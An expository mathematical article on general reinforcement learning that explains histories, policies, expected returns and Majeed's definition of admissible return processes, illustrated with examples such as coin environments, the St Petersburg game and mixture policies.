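# Admissible return processes in general reinforcement learning: when the expected return is finite

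## Histories, policies and the expected return

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn how to act from a numerical reward. The agent acts, its environment responds, the agent receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe general reinforcement learning as a framework for environments that satisfy only minimal structural assumptions. An agent in this framework tries to make its expected return as large as possible. The return is a score for everything that happens from now on, and the expected return is the average of that score over all the ways the future could go. Because the future never ends, this average need not be finite. If two ways of acting both have an infinite expected return, the expected return can't show which is better, however different they are.

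### Agent and environment

Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the Australian National University, sets up the interaction in discrete time steps $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ At each step the agent receives a percept $e_n$, which is whatever reaches it from outside at that moment, and replies with an action $a_n$. Percepts and actions come from two finite sets. The finite history

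$$h_n = e_1 a_1 e_2 a_2 \dots a_{n-1} e_n$$

is the sequence of percepts and actions up to the point where the agent has to choose $a_n$. An infinite history, written $\omega$, is one complete, never-ending run. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot: its percepts are camera and sensor data together with a reward, its actions are motor movements and data packets, and its history is all the data it has ever received or emitted. (Leike lets the agent move first, as Kim and Lee do, while Majeed starts with a percept. Nothing of substance hangs on it.)

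A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together generate the process. The policy gives, for every finite history, a probability distribution over the next action. The environment gives a distribution over the opening percept $e_1$ and, for every finite history and action, a distribution over the next percept. There are no further restrictions, so both may depend on events arbitrarily far back in the history.

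Most work on reinforcement learning uses a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the action just taken. The latest observation therefore serves as the state. If a slot machine jams for good after its thousandth pull but displays the same symbols before and after the nine-hundredth, a player needs the history, not just the last observation, to tell how close it is to jamming. Adding a counter to the state restores the Markov property, and in the extreme case the whole history can be the state. Majeed remarks that general reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process in this last sense, with countably many states, none of which ever repeats.

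Treating each history as a state makes the environment Markov, but this helps only a little because the states never repeat. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, states can recur, and a finite table of probabilities governs the entire future. A history-based environment can change its behaviour at every step, so no finite amount of experience determines the later rewards. Policies also need the full history. As Leike points out, a learning agent acts on what it has seen so far, so its behaviour depends on more than the current state even when the environment is Markov.

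### The probability of a history

Fix one policy and one environment, and every finite history has a definite probability. The environment draws the first percept, the policy draws an action given that percept, the environment draws another percept given both, and so on. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the draws:

$$\mu^\pi(h_n) = \mu(e_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\,\mu(e_2 \mid h_1 a_1) \cdots \pi(a_{n-1} \mid h_{n-1})\,\mu(e_n \mid h_{n-1} a_{n-1}).$$

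The notation $\mu^\pi$ stands for the distribution that the two rules produce together. The agent controls only the $\pi$ factors.

An example environment has two coins, a fair one and a bent one that lands heads with probability 3/4. Each percept is the result of a flip, heads or tails. The first flip uses the fair coin, and after that the agent's action picks the coin for the next flip. If the first percept is heads, the policy picks each coin with probability 1/2. If it is tails, the policy picks the fair coin with probability 1/4 and the bent one with probability 3/4. There are eight possible histories up to the second percept.

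| First percept | Action | Second percept | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | fair | heads | 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 | 4/32 |
| heads | fair | tails | 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 | 4/32 |
| heads | bent | heads | 1/2 · 1/2 · 3/4 | 6/32 |
| heads | bent | tails | 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/4 | 2/32 |
| tails | fair | heads | 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 | 2/32 |
| tails | fair | tails | 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 | 2/32 |
| tails | bent | heads | 1/2 · 3/4 · 3/4 | 9/32 |
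| tails | bent | tails | 1/2 · 3/4 · 1/4 | 3/32 |

The probabilities add up to 1. The second flip lands heads with probability 4/32 + 6/32 + 2/32 + 9/32 = 21/32. With the same two coins, this probability would be 3/4 under a policy that always picks the bent coin.

The product formula gives probabilities for finite histories, but a return is defined on infinite ones. In the coin example, each flip contributes a factor of at most 3/4, so the product over infinitely many flips is 0 for every infinite history. Probabilities are therefore assigned to sets of infinite histories. The cylinder set of a finite history contains all infinite histories that begin with it, and its probability is that of the finite history. These probabilities add up consistently. For example, the runs that begin "tails, bent" have probability 3/8, which is the sum of the probabilities of those that continue with heads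 (9/32) and those that continue with tails (3/32). Carathéodory's extension theorem then yields exactly one probability measure on infinite histories that agrees with all the cylinder probabilities.

We also write $\mu^\pi$ for this measure. It also assigns probabilities to events that cannot be decided from any finite history, such as "heads comes up infinitely often". An event holds almost surely if it has probability 1 under $\mu^\pi$.

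Majeed derives the extension from additivity alone, meaning that when a cylinder splits, the probabilities of its pieces add up to its own. In general the theorem needs slightly more. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025), which carries out the proof in the proof assistant Lean, gives a sufficient extra condition: if a shrinking sequence of sets, each depending on finitely many steps, has no infinite history in common, then the probabilities of the sets must tend to zero. With finitely many percepts and actions this condition always holds, because non-empty sets of this kind keep at least one infinite history in common as they shrink, so additivity is enough in Majeed's setting. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem shows that even with arbitrary percept and action spaces, step-by-step rules that may use the whole past determine a single measure on infinite histories.

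### Rewards and returns

The reward process $R_1, R_2, \dots$ assigns each time step a number determined by the history up to that step. Majeed takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1. In the coin example, $R_n$ is 1 if the $n$-th flip lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A reward can be part of the percept, or a separate function can compute it from the history. Majeed notes that the two are equivalent under mild assumptions.

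A return process is another kind of object. For each time step $n$ it supplies a number $G_n$, possibly infinite, that scores what follows $n$ in an infinite history. An agent at step $n$ cannot in general read $G_n$ off anything it has seen, and waiting longer need not help, because the score can depend on the entire future. The most natural choice is the undiscounted sum, which adds up all future rewards with equal weight:

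$$G_n = R_{n+1} + R_{n+2} + R_{n+3} + \cdots$$

The sum starts at $R_{n+1}$ because the agent already has $R_n$ when it chooses its next action. In the coin example, $G_n$ is the number of heads after the $n$-th flip. Since no reward is negative, the running total never falls, so it either converges to a finite number or grows past every bound, in which case $G_n = \infty$. Other return processes discount later rewards, giving them less weight, or average the rewards instead of summing them.

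$G_n$ belongs to a single run. The expected return $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[G_n]$ belongs to a policy and an environment: it is the average of $G_n$ over infinite histories, weighted by their probability under $\mu^\pi$. Once part of the run has already happened, only the continuations of that part matter. This gives the value of a finite history $h$ of length $n$,

$$V^\pi_\mu(h) = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[G_n \mid h],$$

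the expected return given that the run has begun with $h$. If $\pi$ would never have reached $h$ in the first place, one can still start the product formula at $h$ and let $\pi$ act from there.

For example, if the return counts only the next reward, $G_n = R_{n+1}$, the value after an opening heads is 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 5/8, because the policy in the example then picks each coin half the time. After an opening tails, the value is 1/4 · 1/2 + 3/4 · 3/4 = 11/16. The two openings are equally likely, and the average of the two values is 21/32, the figure from the table.

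The optimal value asks for the best that any policy could do from $h$ onwards:

$$V^*_\mu(h) = \sup_\pi V^\pi_\mu(h).$$

In this example, the optimal value is 3/4 after either opening, and a policy that always picks the bent coin achieves it. In a Markov decision process, one usually treats value as a function of the state, and an agent can improve its estimate each time it returns to that state. Majeed's thesis and *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) use histories in place of states, and a history never recurs, so the agent can't improve its estimate in this way.

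### Infinite expectations and suprema

An average of finite scores can be infinite, but only if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. The scores can then grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

The St Petersburg game shows how a score can be finite almost surely and still have an infinite expectation. A player flips a fair coin until it first lands tails. If that takes $k$ flips, which happens with probability $2^{-k}$, the score is $2^k$. The coin almost surely lands tails eventually, so the score is almost surely finite. But each possible value of $k$ contributes $2^{-k} \cdot 2^k = 1$ to the expected score, and there are infinitely many such values, so the expectation is infinite. If the score is $k$ instead of $2^k$, it is still unbounded, but large scores are rare enough that the expectation is finite, namely 2.

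Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a formula that makes "rare enough" precise. For a non-negative quantity $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \int_0^\infty P(X > b)\,db.$$

The integral is the area under the curve that gives, for each level $b$, the probability that $X$ exceeds $b$. In the St Petersburg game, this curve is a staircase. Its height between $b = 2^{k-1}$ and $b = 2^k$ is $2^{-(k-1)}$, so each step is twice as wide as the one before and half as high. Each step has area 1, and there are infinitely many steps, so the total area is infinite.

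The expected return is also infinite if $X$ itself is infinite with positive probability, even one in a billion. The curve then never drops below that probability, so the area under it is infinite.

For a non-negative $X$, the area always exists, though it may be infinite. So when rewards are never negative, every policy has an expected return under the undiscounted sum, finite or infinite.

The definition of the optimal value also uses a supremum (written "sup"). The supremum of a set of numbers is its least upper bound, the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. It need not belong to the set: the numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on have supremum 1, but none of them equals 1. In an environment given by Wyeth and Hutter, the agent receives a single reward, $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first time step at which it takes action 1. The agent can always get a slightly larger reward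 by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never takes action 1. The optimal value at the start is therefore 1, and no policy achieves it.

A set of numbers with no finite upper bound has supremum $\infty$, even if every number in it is finite, as in the set 1, 2, 3, …. Whether the expected returns of all policies in an environment can form such a set depends on the environment, the return process and the available policies. In section 2.5 of his thesis, Majeed sets a condition to rule this out, and he calls the return processes that meet it admissible.

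## How bounded rewards can add up to an infinite or undefined return

A bound on the rewards limits what an agent can receive in a single step, but an infinite history can contain infinitely many rewarded steps. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) keep every reward between 0 and 1, but to use a plain sum they must also require that the environment's total reward never exceed 1. Majeed likewise remarks that bounded rewards do not make a return admissible. The sum can fail in quite different ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

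The running total of the rewards is $S_N = R_1 + \dots + R_N$. The undiscounted sum $G_1$ leaves out only $R_1$, so it differs from the total over a whole run by at most 1, and if one is infinite, so is the other.

### Rewards that never stop

The textbook example, which *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) also gives, is a reward of 1 at every step. The total after $N$ steps is $N$, so the return is infinite on every infinite history. This doesn't matter if the agent's actions have no effect on the rewards, since every policy is then equally good. But when actions do affect the rewards, a better policy and a worse one can both have an infinite return. In the two-coin environment, each flip lands heads with probability at least 1/2, so the number of heads, and therefore the return, is almost surely infinite under every policy. Always picking the bent coin yields three heads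 in four flips on average and always picking the fair coin yields two, but both policies have an expected return of $\infty$.

Legg and Hutter describe an even simpler environment, in which each reward equals the agent's latest action, 0 or 1. They compare three policies:

- The steady policy always picks 1.
- The coin flipper picks 0 or 1 at random, so it earns 0.5 per step on average.
- The late starter picks 0 for its first 100 actions, then 1 up to action 5,000, and flips a coin from then on.

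After 5,000 actions, the expected totals are 5,000 for the steady policy, 2,500 for the coin flipper and 4,900 for the late starter. From then on, the steady policy's lead over each of the others grows by 0.5 per step, while the late starter stays 2,400 ahead of the coin flipper. All three have an infinite expected return, so they tie under the undiscounted sum, even though the steady policy never falls behind. Legg and Hutter use the comparison to show that the better policy depends on how much one cares about early and late rewards.

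Because of this tie, optimality barely distinguishes between policies. The optimal value in this environment is $\infty$, so any policy that reaches it is optimal, including one that picks 1 only at every thousandth step. The tie remains at every later history, because the return still to come is infinite there too. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes more generally that when total reward over an infinite horizon is unbounded, any policy can be arbitrarily good or bad if it runs for long enough.

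The return can be infinite even when the rewards shrink towards zero. Let $R_n = 1/n$. (With finitely many percepts, a separate function has to compute such rewards from the length of the history.) The terms 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Each doubling of the number of steps therefore adds at least 1/2, so the total grows without bound. It grows so slowly that someone who saw only the first million steps could easily think it was levelling off. The total is about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14.4 after a million, and it takes about $1.5 \times 10^{43}$ steps to reach 100.

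With $R_n = 1/n^2$, the sum does converge. Its limit is $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, and after 1,000 steps less than 0.001 is still to come. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) warns that a sum of infinitely many positive rewards can diverge. Both of these sequences have infinitely many positive rewards, but only one has a divergent sum, so convergence depends on how fast the rewards shrink.

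### Certain death, infinite expected total

In the next environment, the agent receives 1 at every step while it is alive and 0 at every step after its death. It is alive at step $n$ with probability $1/n$. An agent alive at step $n$ therefore survives to the next step with probability $n/(n+1)$, which rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth and 100/101 at the hundredth.

Death is still certain. The probability of living for ever is at most $1/n$ for every $n$, so it is 0. The total reward is the number of steps the agent was alive, and this is almost surely finite. But the expected reward at step $n$ is $1/n$, so the expected total is

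$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = \infty.$$

Most runs have small totals. The total is exactly $k$ with probability $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so half of all runs end with a total of 1, and only one run in a hundred is still going at step 100. The average is infinite entirely because of rare, very long runs. The average total over many simulated runs would never settle, and would tend to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of runs.

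A constant risk of death makes the expected return finite. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while alive and survives each step with probability 0.9, it is alive at step $n$ with probability $0.9^{n-1}$, and its expected return is $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. With a survival probability of 0.999, the expected return is 1,000. Certain death alone doesn't guarantee a finite expected return, because death can also be certain when the risk falls over time and the expected return is infinite. The probability of still being alive has to fall fast enough for its sum over all steps to be finite.

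Majeed writes that the undiscounted sum makes sense only if it is finite almost surely for every policy. This condition is necessary for a finite expected return, since a return that is infinite with positive probability has an infinite expectation. But it is not sufficient, because the environment with falling risk meets it and still has an infinite expected return.

The tie at infinity is a worse problem when the agent can influence its own survival. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with no danger. The other gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the run ends before the reward arrives. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive rewards, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Without the weights, always taking the risk has an expected total of $2(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots) = 2$ and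 always playing safe has an infinite one, so playing safe still ranks higher, as it should. But a policy that takes the risk ten times and then always plays safe has a 1/1,024 chance of surviving the risky steps, and if it does, its total is infinite. Its expected return is therefore also infinite, the same as that of a policy that never takes the risk.

### Waiting and cashing in

An environment can also keep the return finite on every infinite history and still put no upper bound on the expected return across policies. Suppose at each step the agent either waits, which gives a reward of 0, or stops. If it stops at step $k$, it receives a reward of 1 at each of the next $2^k$ steps and 0 after that. Its actions after stopping don't affect the rewards.

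The total is $2^k$ if the agent cashes in at step $k$, and 0 if it waits forever. Every infinite history therefore has a finite total, but the supremum over all policies is $\infty$ because $2^k$ grows without bound as the agent waits longer to cash in.

One more step of waiting always doubles the total reward, so an agent that only compares cashing in now with waiting one more step never cashes in and earns nothing. An agent that plans over a finite horizon does cash in, but the best step to do so gets later without limit as the horizon grows. If only the first 1,000 rewards count, the best plan is to cash in at step 10 and collect 990 of the promised 1,024. If the first million count, the best step is 20. These plans therefore approach the policy of waiting for ever.

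Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, finds the same pattern with the single reward of $1 - 1/t$ from the earlier example. Over $m$ steps, the agent does best to wait until step $m$ to act, so in the limit it never acts. By waiting forever it forgoes at most 1 in that example, whereas the amount it forgoes in the cash-in environment is unbounded.

Each policy so far has a finite expected return, although there is no upper bound across policies. A single random policy can have an infinite expected return. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin at each step and cashes in when the coin first lands heads. It then cashes in at step $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$ and collects $2^k$. This is the St Petersburg game again, except that the agent flips the coin and the environment pays the prize in instalments of 1. The expected return is therefore infinite, even though every infinite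 history has a finite return.

A different coin shows where finite expectations give way. If the agent cashes in with probability $p$ at each step, its expected total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{k-1} p \cdot 2^k = \frac{2p}{2p - 1} \quad \text{for } p > \tfrac12.$$

The expected return is 2 for an agent that cashes in at once ($p = 1$), 3 for $p = 0.75$, 6 for $p = 0.6$ and 51 for $p = 0.51$. It is infinite for $0 < p \le 1/2$, but 0 at $p = 0$, because the agent never cashes in. That policy has the worst expected return, yet giving it a one-in-a-billion chance of cashing in at each step would make its expected return the best possible.

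Forbidding random policies would remove the infinite expectations here, because a deterministic agent cashes in at one fixed step or never. The supremum of expected returns over the remaining policies would still be infinite. A single lottery over cash-in steps, held at the start, could have the same effect as the coin.

### Rewards that cancel

An infinite sum of non-negative rewards is always either finite or infinite, but if some rewards are negative, the return may not exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the environment responds to the agent's $t$-th action with the reward $(-1)^t$, regardless of the action. The running total therefore alternates between $-1$ and $0$. The paper defines a policy's value as the limit of its expected total reward over the first $t$ steps, and in this environment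 that limit does not exist for any policy.

The value isn't infinite either, since the running total always stays between $-1$ and 0. Pairing the rewards from the start, $(-1 + 1) + (-1 + 1) + \cdots$, gives 0, while starting the pairs after the first reward, $-1 + (1 - 1) + (1 - 1) + \cdots$, gives $-1$. The plain sum gives no reason to prefer either bracketing. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, use the same environment and point out that requiring non-negative rewards would rule it out.

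The definition of value matters here. Suppose instead that a fair coin flipped before the start decides whether the alternating sequence begins with $-1$ or $+1$. The expected reward at every step is then 0, so the expected total after any number of steps is 0, and so is its limit. Every policy therefore has value 0 under Alexander and colleagues' definition. But the running total does not converge on any infinite history, so there is no return $G_1$ to average, and the expected return $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[G_1]$ does not exist. The value under their definition also stops existing once the agent has seen its first reward, because the agent then knows the rest of the sequence and the expected total no longer has a limit.

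If the coin instead decides between a reward of $+1$ forever and a reward of $-1$ forever, the return exists on every infinite history. It is $\infty$ on half of the runs and $-\infty$ on the other half, so the expected return would be $\infty - \infty$, which is undefined. The limit of the expected totals is again 0. The two definitions always agree for non-negative rewards, because the monotone convergence theorem guarantees that averaging before or after taking the limit gives the same result, finite or infinite.

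*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) excludes reward sums that diverge, whether to $\infty$, to $-\infty$ or in any other way. It mentions that one way to do this is to cap the size of the $n$-th reward at $2^{-n}$.

### Moving the zero point

Rescaling rewards to remove negative values can make a finite return infinite. Majeed works with rewards between 0 and 1, and justifies this by saying that any bounded rewards can be rescaled to this range "without changing the decision-making process". For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the rescaling replaces each reward $r$ with $(r+1)/2$. The alternating rewards $-1, 1, -1, 1, \dots$, whose return is undefined, become $0, 1, 0, 1, \dots$, whose return is infinite. An endless run of zeros has a return of 0, but rescaling turns it into an endless run of 1/2, whose return is also infinite.

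Whether Majeed's remark is true depends on the return. Under geometric discounting, a reward $m$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^{m-1}$ for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Write $G_n$ for the discounted return before rescaling. After rescaling it is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{m-1}\,\frac{R_{n+m} + 1}{2} = \frac{G_n}{2} + \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

The added constant is the discounted return of a steady reward of 1/2. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that rewards of size at most $R_{\max}$ have a discounted return of size at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the constant is finite. Because it is also the same for every infinite history, the rescaling halves the differences in expected return between policies without changing their ranking, which gives the agent no reason to act differently.

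A constant reward of $1/2$ per step has the undiscounted sum $1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + \cdots$, which is infinite. The table shows this effect for three reward sequences, with $\gamma = 0.9$ in the discounted columns.

| Future rewards before rescaling | Discounted | Discounted, rescaled | Undiscounted | Undiscounted, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | ∞ |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 5 | 0 | ∞ |
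| −1, 0, 0, 0, … | −1 | 4.5 | −1 | ∞ |

Before rescaling, the discounted return and the undiscounted sum rank the sequences in the same order. Rescaling preserves that order only under the discounted return. It also changes the expected total of the agent with a survival chance of 0.9 from 10 to infinity, because the agent now collects 1/2 at every step after its death.

The remark is therefore wrong as a general statement about returns, but this doesn't affect most of the thesis, where Majeed uses geometric discounting. The remark also holds for the returns that Hutter compares. If rewards lie between $a$ and $b$, rescaling them to $[0,1]$ changes an average reward $U$ to $(U-a)/(b-a)$, and it changes a discounted return in the same way if the weights add up to 1.

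Even with discounting, the argument needs every infinite history to receive the same constant. This fails if the agent can end the run, because the shift then applies only to the steps before the end. Alexander and Hutter give the example of two slot machines whose payouts differ only by a shift of one dollar. Nobody should ever quit the machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but everyone should immediately quit the one that always pays between $-1$ and 0 dollars. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are bounded and non-negative, and some action has a non-zero value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If rewards are negative, it seeks out such an action.

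They also show that ending the run has the same value as entering a death state that gives reward 0 forever. The rescaling causes the problem because it changes the rewards received while the run continues but leaves the death reward at 0. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a machine gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Continuing is worth 5 and quitting is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from each of the machine's rewards, continuing is worth $-5$, so quitting is better. If we also subtract 1 from the death state's reward, quitting is worth $-10$, and continuing is again better by 5.

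Under the undiscounted sum, subtracting 1 from the other rewards but leaving the death reward at 0 can reverse the agent's choice, as with the slot machines. If 1 is also subtracted from the death reward, every return that was finite becomes $-\infty$.

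## The definition of an admissible return process

In some of the environments above, a single policy has an infinite expected return. In others, each policy may have a finite one, but the expected returns grow without limit from one policy to the next. Majeed rules out both with a single condition, Definition 2.15 of his thesis. He calls a return process $\{G_n : n \ge 1\}$ admissible if

$$\sup_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[G_n] < \infty \quad \text{for all time steps } n.$$

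In other words, for each step there is a finite number that no policy's expected return exceeds.

### Returns, policies, steps and the environment

Majeed allows $G_n$ to be any real number or $\infty$. An infinite return on some infinite histories does not affect the expected return if those histories have probability 0 under every policy. For example, an agent with a constant risk of death could live for ever and collect an infinite total, but this has probability 0. Majeed introduces expectations only for integrable functions, whose expectations are finite by definition. Taken literally, this would assume that the expected return is finite, which is part of what the definition should test, so the definition has to allow infinite expectations as well.

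The supremum is over all policies, including random ones and ones that use the whole history. Only high expected returns can exceed the bound, so a single good policy can make a return process inadmissible, however badly the other policies do. For example, in the environment where each reward equals the agent's latest action, always picking 0 gives a return of 0 but always picking 1 gives an infinite return, so the undiscounted sum is not admissible there.

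The return of a single run can exceed the supremum of expected returns, but a finite supremum limits how likely a very high return can be. Suppose returns are non-negative and no policy has an expected return above $B$. If a policy has a return of at least $b$ with probability $q$, those runs alone contribute at least $qb$ to its expected return, so $q$ is at most $B/b$. With $B = 5$, no policy has more than a 1 in 200 chance of a return of 1,000 or more. The cash-in environment has no such limit, which is why a policy that stops at step 10 can get 1,024 for certain.

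The condition must hold at every $n$, but the bound may differ from step to step. For example, the return $G_n = nR_{n+1}$, which multiplies the next reward by the current step number, is admissible because it is never more than $n$. There may be no single bound that works for all steps. The expectation averages over whole runs, not over the continuations of one history, so the policy also chooses the first $n-1$ actions and can favour the histories with the highest expected returns.

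Admissibility depends on both the return process and the environment $\mu$, which the definition holds fixed. For example, the undiscounted sum is admissible in an environment with a constant risk of death but inadmissible in one that gives a reward of 1 forever. Even if a return process is admissible in every environment in a class, the bound can differ between environments, and there may be no single bound that works for all of them. This matters to an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in.

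### Four degrees of finiteness

In the sentence before the definition, Majeed says that a return must be finite almost surely for every policy and every environment of interest to be a meaningful notion of utility. This requirement differs from admissibility and, for non-negative returns in a given environment, is weaker. The table compares the two with a stronger condition and an intermediate one. Each condition implies those below it.

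| Condition on a non-negative $G_n$ | Meaning | Example that fails the condition in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded return | Some finite $C$ satisfies $G_n \le C$ on every infinite history | |
| Admissible | Some finite $B$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[G_n] \le B$ for every policy | Constant risk of death |
| Finite expectation for each policy | $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[G_n] < \infty$ for every policy | Cashing in, if all policies are deterministic |
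| Finite almost surely for each policy | $G_n < \infty$ with probability 1 under every policy | Certain death with a falling risk |

Majeed doesn't compare these conditions when he introduces the definition, but each implication has a one-line proof. If $G_n$ never exceeds $C$, its expected value under any policy doesn't either, so a bounded return is admissible. If the supremum of the expected returns is finite, every expected return is finite, because none exceeds the supremum. If an expected return is finite, the return is finite with probability one, because a return that is infinite with positive probability has an infinite expectation.

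An admissible return need not be bounded. If an agent has a constant risk of death at each step, its expected return is finite, but it can survive for any number of steps, so its actual return can exceed any given number.

If the agent cannot randomise, the return in the cash-in environment has a finite expectation under every policy, but the return process is not admissible. If the agent can randomise, the policy that flips a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stop violates both conditions.

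### Mixing infinitely many policies

For non-negative returns, the two conditions are always equivalent if the agent may use any random policy. Suppose the expected returns at step $n$ had no common bound. Then for each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ there would be a policy $\pi_k$ with an expected return of at least $2^k$. Draw one of these policies by lot at the start, choosing $\pi_k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, and follow it throughout. The expected return is then at least

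$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k} \cdot 2^k = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty.$$

If this lottery counts as a policy, some policy has an infinite expected return. So if every policy has a finite expected return, the expected returns must have a common bound.

The monograph *Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (van der Wal, 1981) already uses this argument, with the same powers of two, for Markov decision processes with countably many states. It assumes that the expected sum of the positive rewards is finite for each strategy, and concludes that the supremum of this expectation over strategies is finite too. The paper *Convergent Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1975) states the corresponding equivalence for the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and credits it essentially to Derman, Strauch and Veinott.

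The lottery is not obviously a policy, because a policy assigns action probabilities to finite histories, and the outcome of the initial draw is not part of the history. Alexander and colleagues point out that a program could store the outcome in memory, but that a policy in the abstract framework has no such memory. They solve this with a policy that calculates, from the actions so far, how likely each candidate is to have been drawn.

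Write $P^\pi(h)$ for the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the actions in $h$. If the candidates $\pi_k$ have positive weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the mixture policy $\rho$ picks action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

$$\rho(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_k w_k P^{\pi_k}(ha)}{\sum_k w_k P^{\pi_k}(h)}.$$

(If the denominator is 0, none of the candidates would have taken the actions in $h$, and $\rho$ picks all actions with equal probability.) Someone who knew the weights but not the outcome of the draw, and who updated by Bayes' rule after each action, would assign the same probabilities to the next action.

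Suppose a mixture policy combines two policies in the two-coin environment, each with weight 1/2. One always picks the fair coin, and the other picks each coin with probability 1/2. The mixture first picks the fair coin with probability 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. After that pick, the weight of the always-fair policy rises from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so the mixture picks the fair coin again with probability 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6. The probability of picking it twice in a row is therefore 3/4 · 5/6 = 5/8. Drawing one of the two policies at the start and following it throughout gives the same probability, 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 5/8. A single pick of the bent coin rules out the always-fair policy, and the mixture behaves like the other policy from then on. How the coins land doesn't affect the weights, because a given coin has the same chance of heads whichever policy picked it.

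Alexander and colleagues prove that the mixture always matches the lottery. When the fractions along a history are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves $P^\rho(h) = \sum_k w_k P^{\pi_k}(h)$. The probability of a history is this product times the environment's factors, and those are the same for every policy. Hence

$$\mu^\rho(h) = \sum_k w_k\, \mu^{\pi_k}(h).$$

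The mixture's expected total reward is then the weighted average of the candidates' expected totals, provided these exist.

Their definition and theorem cover finitely many candidates, and the argument with powers of two needs infinitely many, but the construction extends to a countable list. Both sums in the fraction still converge, because $P^{\pi_k}(h)$ is never more than 1. Adding up the numerators over all actions still gives the denominator, so $\rho$ is a policy, and the cancellation works as before. The measure $\mu^\rho$ therefore agrees with the weighted average of the measures $\mu^{\pi_k}$ on every cylinder set. Only one probability measure has these cylinder probabilities, so the two agree on every event. In particular, for each level $b$,

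$$\mu^\rho(G_n > b) = \sum_k w_k\, \mu^{\pi_k}(G_n > b).$$

The expectation of a non-negative return is the area under the curve of these probabilities. For non-negative curves, the area under an infinite sum is the sum of the areas, so $\mathbb{E}^\rho_\mu[G_n] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi_k}_\mu[G_n]$. The weights are $2^{-k}$ and the expected returns are at least $2^k$, so each term is at least 1 and the sum is infinite, which completes the proof. The return doesn't have to be a sum of rewards.

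In the cash-in environment, let $\pi_k$ be the policy that waits until step $k$ and then stops. The mixture policy gives each $\pi_k$ weight $2^{-k}$. An agent still waiting at step $k$ may be following $\pi_k$ or any later policy. These policies have total weight $2^{-(k-1)}$, and $\pi_k$ has half of it. The mixture policy therefore stops with probability 1/2 at every step, so it is the same policy as the coin flipper.

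Van der Wal handles countable lotteries with a lemma from Hordijk's 1974 book. For any such lottery, the lemma gives a strategy that depends only on the current state and the time and has the same probabilities as the lottery for the state and action at each step. This is enough for a sum of rewards, because each reward's expectation depends on only one step, but it is not enough for every return. Suppose there is one state, and a fair lottery decides between always going left and always going right. The lemma's strategy flips a fair coin at every step. If the return is 1 for never changing direction and 0 otherwise, its expectation is 1 under the lottery but 0 under the coin flips. The mixture policy picks a direction at random and then keeps it, so its expected return is 1, the same as under the lottery. If histories serve as states, the lemma's strategy also keeps its first direction,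 because the current state then includes all earlier actions.

### Deterministic policies

The equivalence can fail without random policies, as it does in the cash-in environment, because a mixture of deterministic policies is usually random.

But the environment may supply the randomness that a deterministic policy lacks. Suppose the cash-in environment also shows the agent the result of a fair coin flip before each action, and these flips don't affect the payout. A deterministic policy can then cash in as soon as the coin lands heads, which gives it the same infinite expected return as an agent that flips its own coin. Whether every deterministic policy has a finite expected return can therefore depend on percepts that have nothing to do with the rewards.

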